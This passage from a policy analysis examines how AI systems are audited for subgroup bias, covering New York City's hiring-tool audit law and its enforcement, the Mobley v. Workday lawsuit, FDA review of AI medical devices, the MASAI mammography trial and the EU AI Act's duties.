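In 83% of the audits that Gerchick and colleagues collected, some applicants had not given their sex or race. In several, most applicants were missing from the calculation. The researchers worked out how much this could matter by assuming that all the unknown applicants belonged to one group. That group's true selection rate must then lie between two limits:

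selected ÷ (applicants + unknown) and (selected + unknown) ÷ (applicants + unknown)

Suppose a tool selected half the men and 180 of 400 women, so the women's impact ratio is 0.90. Another 100 applicants did not state their sex. If all 100 were women and the tool rejected them, it selected 180 of 500 women, or 36%, and the ratio is 0.72. If all 100 were women and the tool selected them, the rate is 56% and the ratio is 1.12.

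When the researchers did this for the published audits, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. This is an extreme case, since the missing applicants are unlikely to all come from one group. When they instead assumed the missing applicants had the same mix of sex and race as the others, 28% of the ratios could have been below 0.8.

The law also lets employers pool their data, so a company can post an audit that includes little or nothing from its own hiring. Gerchick and colleagues found identical results in reports on HireVue's hiring tools posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington, and think the results probably came from the same analyses. An applicant often can't tell how much of an employer's own hiring an audit covers. If there are too few real records, an auditor may use test data. Some used scores from a random number generator, which don't measure how the tool treats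 people.

An auditor may leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data. In the 2024 study, this removed a fifth of the impact ratios, mostly those for Indigenous groups. The law does not require any figures for age or disability.

### The state checks the city

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed how the city enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025 and called the enforcement "ineffective" in a report published in December 2025, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied on complaints, but 75% of the Comptroller's test calls to the city hotline never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.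 They write for DCI Consulting Group, which sells the bias audits the law requires.

The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations. All 32 came from lists of companies that had published audits, so neither review covered companies that had not.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. It accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, and promised to monitor the annual audits and consult the city's technology office more. But it declined to look for violations that no one had complained about, or to study why it received so few complaints. Applicants are unlikely to know whether an employer's tool needs an audit, so a lack of complaints is weak evidence that employers are obeying the law.

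The city has since passed Local Law 25 of 2026, which orders a study of how such tools affect employees (New York City Council's *A Local Law to conduct a study and publish a report* (2026)). The study may produce better evidence, but ordering it does not change what employers' auditors have to measure.

### What an auditor needs

Obermeyer's team had a measure of illness separate from the cost label, and they knew each patient's race. These data mattered more to their main finding than being able to read the model's code. New York's auditors usually have no outcome data, and their records of sex and race are often incomplete.

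Collecting more personal data raises privacy concerns. Applicants may not want to tell an employer their race, and research cited by Wright and colleagues found that disclosing it can lead to discrimination. Employers can keep the information from recruiters and show the auditor only totals, as Amsterdam did with the journalists who examined its welfare model. Gerchick and colleagues also want auditors to publish the selection rate for applicants who did not state their sex or race, which requires no extra personal data and could narrow the range of possible impact ratios.

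Local Law 144 does not specify what access an auditor should have. Cen and Alur note that it also does not say what evidence to collect or how to interpret it. Most employers lease their tools, so the auditors they hire typically cannot examine the vendor's software or training data directly. Vendors can object that such access would expose trade secrets. Gerchick and colleagues suggest a compromise from Casper and colleagues, which lets the auditor run any test through a remote connection without seeing the model's weights. For public bodies, Ragnedda and Ruiu recommend contracts that guarantee access to documents, change logs and independent tests. A public body has more leverage to obtain these terms before it buys.

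An auditor with full access to a system could still miss its main fault by taking the prediction target for granted. Ragnedda and Ruiu argue that an audit should identify who chose what the system predicts, what alternatives they considered and why they thought the chosen measure represented the real goal. In the hospital case, those questions would have drawn attention to the use of cost as the target. An auditor can complete New York's audit without asking what a hiring tool was trained to predict.

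The law requires auditors to be independent, with no financial stake in the employer or the result, but the employer still chooses and pays them, so it could look for a lenient one. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even though demographic data were missing for most applicants, and Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool. This does not prove that the auditor was lenient, because employers may have kept any failures private. Licensing auditors is one possible safeguard. Some auditors also criticise the law. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, 2025), written by two people who work for an audit firm, raises concerns about the reliability of the data and about the groups the law covers.

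Publication also needs clearer rules. Some employers or auditors replaced old audits with new ones at the same web address, so readers couldn't compare years without an archived copy. Gerchick and colleagues want a public register that keeps every version, and want employers to file an audit before they use a tool. Requiring employers to file would reduce the advantage of not publishing, provided the city checked who had failed to do so. Lawmakers could also protect employers from lawsuits based on published results, but applicants harmed by a tool would then lose evidence they might need.

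### Mobley v. Workday

A court can order a company to produce records that it would not give an auditor. In 2023 Derek Mobley sued Workday, whose software many employers use to screen applicants, arguing that the software discriminates by race, age and disability. Mobley, who is Black, over 40 and disabled, says he applied for more than 100 jobs at employers that use Workday and was rejected each time. In 2024 the court dismissed the claim of intentional discrimination but held that Workday could count as an employer in the case, according to ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’*.

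Workday denies discriminating. It told ITPro that its customers control hiring decisions and that its tools consider "only job qualifications", not protected traits. But leaving such traits out did not prevent disparities in Amsterdam's welfare model or in Alcarva's credit study. The plaintiffs argue that employment gaps, which can result from illness or disability, can act as a proxy for such traits.

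On 22 June 2026 Judge Rita Lin allowed most of the claims to proceed, according to Black Enterprise's *Workday Loses Bid To Dismiss AI Hiring Bias Lawsuit* (2026). She dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants on procedural grounds. Applicants from outside California can rely on that state's law because they allege that Workday designed and ran the tools there, as lawyers explain in Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire*. The court has not ruled on whether the software discriminates.

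The age claim has gone furthest as a group case. In May 2025 the court provisionally allowed applicants to pursue it together. Winston Cooks' *Federal Court Authorizes Notice in Lawsuit Challenging AI Hiring Software* (2026) invited people who had applied through Workday since September 2020, while aged 40 or older, to join by 7 March 2026. More than 15,000 people joined. New York's audits would be little help to them because the law covers only sex, race and ethnicity.

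On 10 November 2026 Workday asked the court to break up this group and to reject wider classes that could include millions of applicants. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), which links to the filings, reports that the company sees no evidence that its AI scored the people who joined. Workday also says the three disputed features came from two companies, were trained on different data and work according to each customer's settings.

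If the settings matter as much as Workday says, a company can learn little about its own hiring from an audit based on other employers' data. By the same argument, rejected applicants could have to sue separately, although few could afford the statistical work needed to show a pattern. According to Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*, the hearing on whether to break up the group suing over age discrimination is set for 9 March 2027.

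## Approval before use: US medical device review and the EU AI Act

The applicants suing Workday could act only after employers had rejected them. US law tries to catch faulty medical devices earlier, by requiring companies to get permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before they sell a device. The EU AI Act takes a similar approach to AI used in medicine, credit, hiring, welfare and policing. The Act's requirements for these systems have not yet taken effect, but the FDA has authorised AI devices since 1995, and its record provides evidence of how well review before sale works.

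### Clearance by comparison

Suppose a company has a neural network that looks for pneumothorax on chest X-rays and moves suspicious images to the front of the radiologist's queue. The company will probably apply for 510(k) clearance, which requires showing that the device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, called the predicate. RAPS (2025), a society for regulatory professionals, reports that 877 of the 903 AI devices on the FDA's list in August 2024 came through this route. Another 22 took the De Novo route, in which the maker of a new type of device shows that it is safe and effective without using a predicate. That device can then serve as the predicate for later ones (PolicyRisk, *FDA Gives Radiology Detection Software a Regulatory Middle Ground*).

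The company files test results and a comparison of the two products. It can usually test the network on stored X-rays that radiologists have labelled, rather than on new patients. Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, found reports of clinical performance studies for about half the devices on the list. For another quarter, the maker said it had done none. Most of the studies used past records, and only 2% were randomised trials. Fewer than a third included data by sex, and a quarter looked at age groups.

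*1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* raises the objection that comparison with a predicate can pass a gap in the evidence from one product to the next. If the predicate's maker tested it mostly on patients who already had a chest drain, the new network can match its sensitivity on similar images. A third product can then match the second, even though nobody has tested any of them on enough untreated patients.

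Oakden-Rayner and Dunnmon, who both worked on the chest drain study, proposed a remedy in *Improving Medical AI Safety by Addressing Hidden Stratification* soon after releasing that study as a preprint. They imagine a doctor and a model that each detect 95% of cancers, when 5% of all cancers are a rare, aggressive type. Out of 1,000 cancers, 50 are aggressive, and the doctor and the model each miss 50. The model could therefore miss every aggressive cancer and still match the doctor's detection rate.

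Oakden-Rayner and Dunnmon want professional bodies to list the types of each disease that a model is likely to miss and that would be dangerous to miss. Regulators would then ask for results on those types. For pneumothorax, the list would include patients without a drain, who made up a fifth of the cases in the 2020 study. To measure a sensitivity of 85% to within 5 points, the company would need about 196 such cases. It could search for them specifically, or collect about 980 pneumothoraces at random to get that many. Oakden-Rayner and Dunnmon also want experts to examine a model's errors after it goes into use, to catch types missing from the list.

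In October 2025 a petition asked the FDA to exempt four types of radiology software, including triage software like the network in this example, from 510(k) clearance under certain conditions. It cited an "innovation gap" in radiology AI, according to AuntMinnie's *Petition to U.S. FDA proposes alternative pathway for radiology AI*. The FDA refused on 1 April 2026. Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices* reports that the agency cited variable performance, the risk of false results and the limits of monitoring after sale. The refusal may not be final, since a Federal Register notice of 16 September concerns the same exemption, according to *CDRH New* (2026), the FDA's log of device news.

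### Updates and monitoring after sale

The company will sometimes want to retrain its network, for example on images from a new make of X-ray machine. Under the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), it can seek approval for such updates in advance by submitting a plan that describes the intended changes, how the company will make and test each one, and what could go wrong. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the company can make those changes without a new application for each (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025). Changes outside the plan may still need a new application.

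How well a plan protects a subgroup depends on its tests. In this invented example, an update improves the network for patients with a drain and makes it worse for those without:

| | Cases | Detected before the update | Detected after the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a drain | 800 | 760 (95%) | 784 (98%) |
| Without a drain | 200 | 160 (80%) | 140 (70%) |
| All | 1,000 | 920 (92.0%) | 924 (92.4%) |

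If the plan requires only that overall sensitivity not fall, the company can release this update. A separate limit for patients without a drain would block it. Change plans are still uncommon. Of the 168 AI devices the FDA authorised in 2024, 28 had one, according to *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*.

Once a device is on sale, the FDA relies heavily on reports of harm and malfunctions, collected in a database called MAUDE. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* examined the reports on AI devices that entered the market between 2010 and 2023. Much of the information was missing, vague or wrong, and the reports contained nothing about how representative a model's training data were. People also can't report a failure they haven't recognised. If the network leaves a pneumothorax in the ordinary queue and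 a radiologist finds it two hours later, staff may see only a late diagnosis on a busy day. The hospital would have to count such cases to learn that they occur mostly in untreated patients.

The FDA's broader guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), covers a device's whole life but is still a draft marked "not for implementation". It includes an example public summary with a model card, which is a short standard description of a model and its tests. The FDA has put the final version on the B-list of its guidance agenda, which is for lower priorities, and its log shows no final version as of 24 September 2026.

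### Advice software that needs no clearance

Some software that advises health professionals is exempt from FDA review under a 2016 law. The chest X-ray network does not qualify for the exemption because it analyses images. A program that reads a patient's record and recommends a treatment can qualify if the professional can review the basis for the recommendation and does not have to rely mainly on the software.

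FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the final guidance on this exemption, is more lenient than the earlier version. It no longer treats use in time-critical decisions as a reason to deny the exemption, according to the National Law Review. The FDA also does not intend to enforce its device rules against software that gives a single recommendation when only one option is "clinically appropriate". Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) points out that the agency does not define that phrase.

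These changes could matter for sepsis alerts, which call for quick decisions. But software that uses continuous measurements generally still falls outside the exemption, according to Mondaq's *Drawing The Device Line* (2026). The exemption rests on the assumption that doctors who can see the basis for a recommendation will catch its mistakes, but the experiments described earlier give reason to doubt this. If the exempt software comes with a certified health record, the HTI-1 disclosure rule may be the only federal check on it. In July 2026 the FDA asked the public for evidence on how exempt software affects patient safety.

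For language models, the FDA has so far published only a discussion paper, in August 2026. The FDA (2026) suggests evaluating generative AI devices somewhat as medical schools evaluate doctors. Before reaching patients, a device would undergo benchmark tests and then a clinical confirmation that it works as intended. A later rule would have to settle, among other things, whether the clinical step would include results by subgroup.

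### What the public summaries leave out

Bissoto and colleagues counted 1,247 AI devices on the FDA's list for May 2025. The list had 1,614 after an update on 4 September 2026, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026). The agency publishes a summary of the evidence for most devices, but few describe the patients in the tests.

The most widely quoted figures come from a 2024 review by Muralidharan, Adewale and colleagues, *A scoping review of reporting gaps in FDA-approved AI medical devices*, which covered 692 devices from 1995 to 2023. According to *Artificial intelligence in cardiology*, the review found that 3.6% of the device summaries gave race or ethnicity, 0.9% gave socioeconomic status, and 77.9% gave no demographic data. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* examined 691 devices from the same period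 and put the share without demographic data at 95.5%, so the result depends considerably on what a reviewer counts as demographic data.

Newer summaries contain more information. Of the 168 devices from 2024, 43.5% had summaries with data on sex and 15.5% had summaries with data on race or ethnicity. However, a summary can include the number of Black patients in a test without including how many of their illnesses the device missed. Even full results by race, sex and age would not reveal a failure in patients without a chest drain.

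The summaries may also omit results that the company gave the FDA in confidence, so the 3.6% figure reflects only what a hospital can check before it buys a device.

### Recalls and missing studies

Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, matched 950 AI devices to the FDA's recall records and found 182 recall events affecting 60 devices, including 109 events for diagnostic or measurement errors. About 43% of all the recall events came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate for all 510(k) devices. After adjustment for type of company, medical specialty and period of clearance, devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7).

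A later paper, *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), found a weaker connection between recalls and the lack of a clinical performance study. The recall rate was 7.8% for devices without a study and 2.6% for devices with one. After the researchers adjusted for other characteristics, the estimated risk of a recall within a year was 4.9% for a typical device without a study and 3.7% for the same device with one, and the uncertainty ranges overlapped widely. If the public record did not state whether there had been a study, the recall hazard was 1.39 times as high as with a study (range 0.84 to 3.52). That range includes no effect, although the abstract reports an increased likelihood of recall.

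Hardware may explain some of the raw difference. The recall rate was 12.1% for products that combine software with equipment and 2.1% for software alone. But Ren and colleagues also adjusted for problems that users and makers reported after sale. If poor testing leads to such problems, which then lead to recalls, the adjusted result understates the effect of poor testing.

Recalls are also a poor measure of subgroup failure, because a company recalls a device only after someone has noticed a fault. Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices in the 2025 study but accounted for 92% of the recall events. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push these companies to launch too early. The companies' devices may also have more users, who notice more faults.

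### A trial with 106,000 women

The MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) in Sweden tested a breast screening AI system far more thoroughly than 510(k) clearance requires. Researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two ways of reading their mammograms. In the standard group, two radiologists read every mammogram, as is normal in Europe. In the other group, a commercial AI system, which Femtech Insider identifies as ScreenPoint Medical's Transpara, first scored each examination for cancer risk. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9 and two read those scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. The system also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

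The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next one is due. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026) report the rates in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, and ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) gives the counts.

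| | With AI | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

AI support cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%. This is equivalent to an average of about 1.12 readings per examination instead of two, so only about one woman in eight needed a second reader.

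The AI group had 12% fewer interval cancers, but the confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The researchers had decided in advance to count AI support as no worse if they could rule out a 20% increase, and the result just meets that standard. It doesn't establish ecancer's claim that AI reduces interval cancers.

The gain in sensitivity may be smaller than it appears. Random assignment should give both groups about the same number of cancers, but doctors found 420 in the AI group and 355 in the other. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, while interval cancers fell by only 11. Some of the other 65 would probably have appeared at a later screening, and some might never have caused symptoms. Excluding all 65 lowers sensitivity in the AI group to 273 out of 355, or 77%, and reduces the gain from 7 points to 3. Most of the extra cancers were small and had not spread to the lymph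 nodes, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. Later screening rounds should show how many of them were clinically important.

The trial could be informative without anyone understanding how the system calculates its scores. Women were assigned to groups at random, so a difference in outcomes too large to be chance must come from how the hospitals read the mammograms. This includes how radiologists reacted to the scores, so the result already reflects any automation bias. The trial applied Alex John London's proposed standard of careful testing in place of an explanation.

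Its results for subgroups are more limited. Sensitivity was higher with AI across age groups and levels of breast density, but the researchers did not collect data on race or ethnicity. Even if they had, a group making up 5% of the women would have had about four interval cancers with AI and five without, which is too few to compare. The estimate of sensitivity with AI for that group would have been based on about 21 cancers, with a margin of error of 17 percentage points.

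Other countries may not get the same result. The trial used one AI system and one type of mammography machine at four Swedish sites, with radiologists who had at least moderate experience. In the United States, one radiologist usually reads a mammogram, so there is usually no second reading to eliminate. A hospital that buys a newer version of the software would also be using a model the trial did not test.

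### The EU AI Act's duties

The EU AI Act gives different duties to the provider, which develops a system, and the deployer, which uses it. For high-risk systems, most duties fall on the provider. A bank that builds its own credit-scoring system, or substantially changes one it has bought, counts as a provider, according to IT Finanzmagazin.

Article 10 of the EU AI Act requires training and test data to be relevant, sufficiently representative, as free of errors as possible, and suited to the place and setting where people will use the system. The provider must also look for biases that could harm people's health, safety or rights. A developer that trained a chest X-ray model at two hospitals would have to check whether their patients resemble those elsewhere. But representative records can still contain biased labels, as the referrals from Amsterdam's caseworkers may have, and adding more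 people from each group would not correct them.

Testing for bias may require sensitive data such as ethnicity. The original Article 10 allowed providers of high-risk systems to use such data to look for bias. Since July 2026, Article 4a has extended this permission to deployers and to other AI systems, with the safeguards described earlier for credit scoring. A bank may therefore use the data to run the test, but Article 4a does not require it to.

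The Act's documentation requirements may be its most useful ones for finding subgroup failures. Under Article 11 and Annex IV, the technical file must include the system's accuracy overall and for the specific groups on whom it is meant to be used. Under Article 13, the instructions for deployers must include performance by group "when appropriate". Few FDA summaries include this much detail. Authorities can demand the technical file, but the public cannot. However, providers must enter most of the listed high-risk systems in an EU database, along with their instructions, so an outsider may be able to read the group figures for a hiring or credit tool. High-risk systems for policing go into a separate section that the public cannot see.

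Article 14 requires systems to be designed so that people can oversee them, recognise their limits and override them, and it mentions automation bias. When a system identifies someone from biometric data such as their face, two people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it, although the law allows exceptions for police. The Act does not cover British police, but the officers who arrested Alvi Choudhury had also checked the match by eye.

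Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but sets no minimum. The provider chooses the accuracy measures and declares the results in the instructions for use. An overall average would satisfy the wording of the Article, so protection for small groups depends mainly on Articles 10, 11 and 13.

Article 72 requires the provider to keep collecting and analysing data on the system's performance after sale, and Article 73 requires it to report serious incidents. Deployers must monitor the system and inform the provider of risks. As with MAUDE, incident reports will miss failures that look like ordinary decisions. The provider also needs outcome data that only its customers have, and nobody has that data for refused borrowers or rejected applicants.

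### Who checks, and from when

Article 43 determines who checks a system against these duties before sale. The July 2026 amendment postponed the duties to two dates:

| Use | Duties begin | Who checks before sale |
|---|---|---|
| Credit scoring, hiring, welfare benefits | 2 December 2027 | The provider |
| Identifying people by their faces | 2 December 2027 | The provider if it follows EU standards, otherwise an outside body |
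| Medical devices that need outside assessment | 2 August 2028 | The body that assesses the device |

A substantial change to a system requires a new assessment. If a system keeps learning in use, changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment do not count as substantial, similar to the FDA's change plans. Systems on the market before the rules start applying to them are generally exempt until someone significantly changes their design, though public authorities' systems have a separate deadline. A lender could therefore keep using an old credit model for years without meeting the new duties.

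Breaking these rules can cost up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small companies and start-ups.

The Act leaves most of the technical detail to standards. Under Article 40, a provider that follows a harmonised EU standard is presumed to meet the duties the standard covers. The European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, missed their 2025 deadline for writing these standards, and the delay was a main reason for postponing the duties. Their first draft, on quality management, went out for public comment in October 2025. Without finished standards, providers have no agreed way to decide how many cases from a subgroup make their data "sufficiently representative".

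### Too weak or too costly

Self-assessment is a weakness because the company that wants to sell a hiring tool decides whether the tool's data and accuracy are good enough, and it may be the only one to examine the technical file before sale. Employers in New York decided for themselves whether the city's law covered them, and that experience is a reason for caution.

Outside review does not guarantee a good subgroup test. FDA staff review every 510(k) application, but for most devices the public can't learn how well the product works for different groups of patients. The evidence a reviewer must ask for matters at least as much as who does the review. Neither FDA review nor the EU AI Act routinely requires results for the dangerous subtypes that Oakden-Rayner and Dunnmon want tested.

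Meeting the Act's duties would also not have ensured that Amsterdam's model worked, because the city had already taken many of the same precautions. The Act does not generally require a silent trial on new cases before a system affects people. For a welfare or credit model, such a trial might reveal more problems than a longer technical file would.

Clinical validation requires a lot of time, money and expertise from companies and researchers, according to *Challenges and Recommendations in Regulating AI Medical Devices in the European Union*, a review of published work. The review also finds that the responsibilities of those who run studies are unclear where device law, clinical trial law and the AI Act overlap. It links these problems to weak evidence, because developers who cannot afford broader tests train and validate their models on data from one institution.

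Trials like MASAI are clearly too expensive and slow to run for every product. MASAI took nearly five years from the first participant to the full results, and the FDA cleared at least 255 radiology AI devices in 2025, according to AuntMinnie's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*. But the AI Act does not require such trials. In its 2021 impact assessment, the European Commission estimated that compliance would cost about €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth €170,000, plus up to €7,500 for verification. These estimates predate the final law and the standards, so actual costs could be considerably higher.

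There is little direct evidence that review keeps useful products off the market. The growth of the FDA's list shows that 510(k) clearance has not stopped companies from selling AI devices, but the list omits products that nobody developed because of the cost. Nobody can measure the effect of the AI Act's high-risk duties yet, because none has applied to a product.

The work a subgroup test requires depends mostly on the data. A pneumothorax developer that already has enough untreated cases only needs radiologists to label the drains. A bank may have to obtain sensitive data first, and if it finds a bias, it must retrain the model and change its procedures. Isaca, a professional association for IT auditors, told IT Finanzmagazin that this takes months and advised banks to start testing in 2026. Isaca's members would get some of that work, but Amsterdam's experience supports the advice. Almost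 a year passed between the city's first finding of bias and the start of its pilot.
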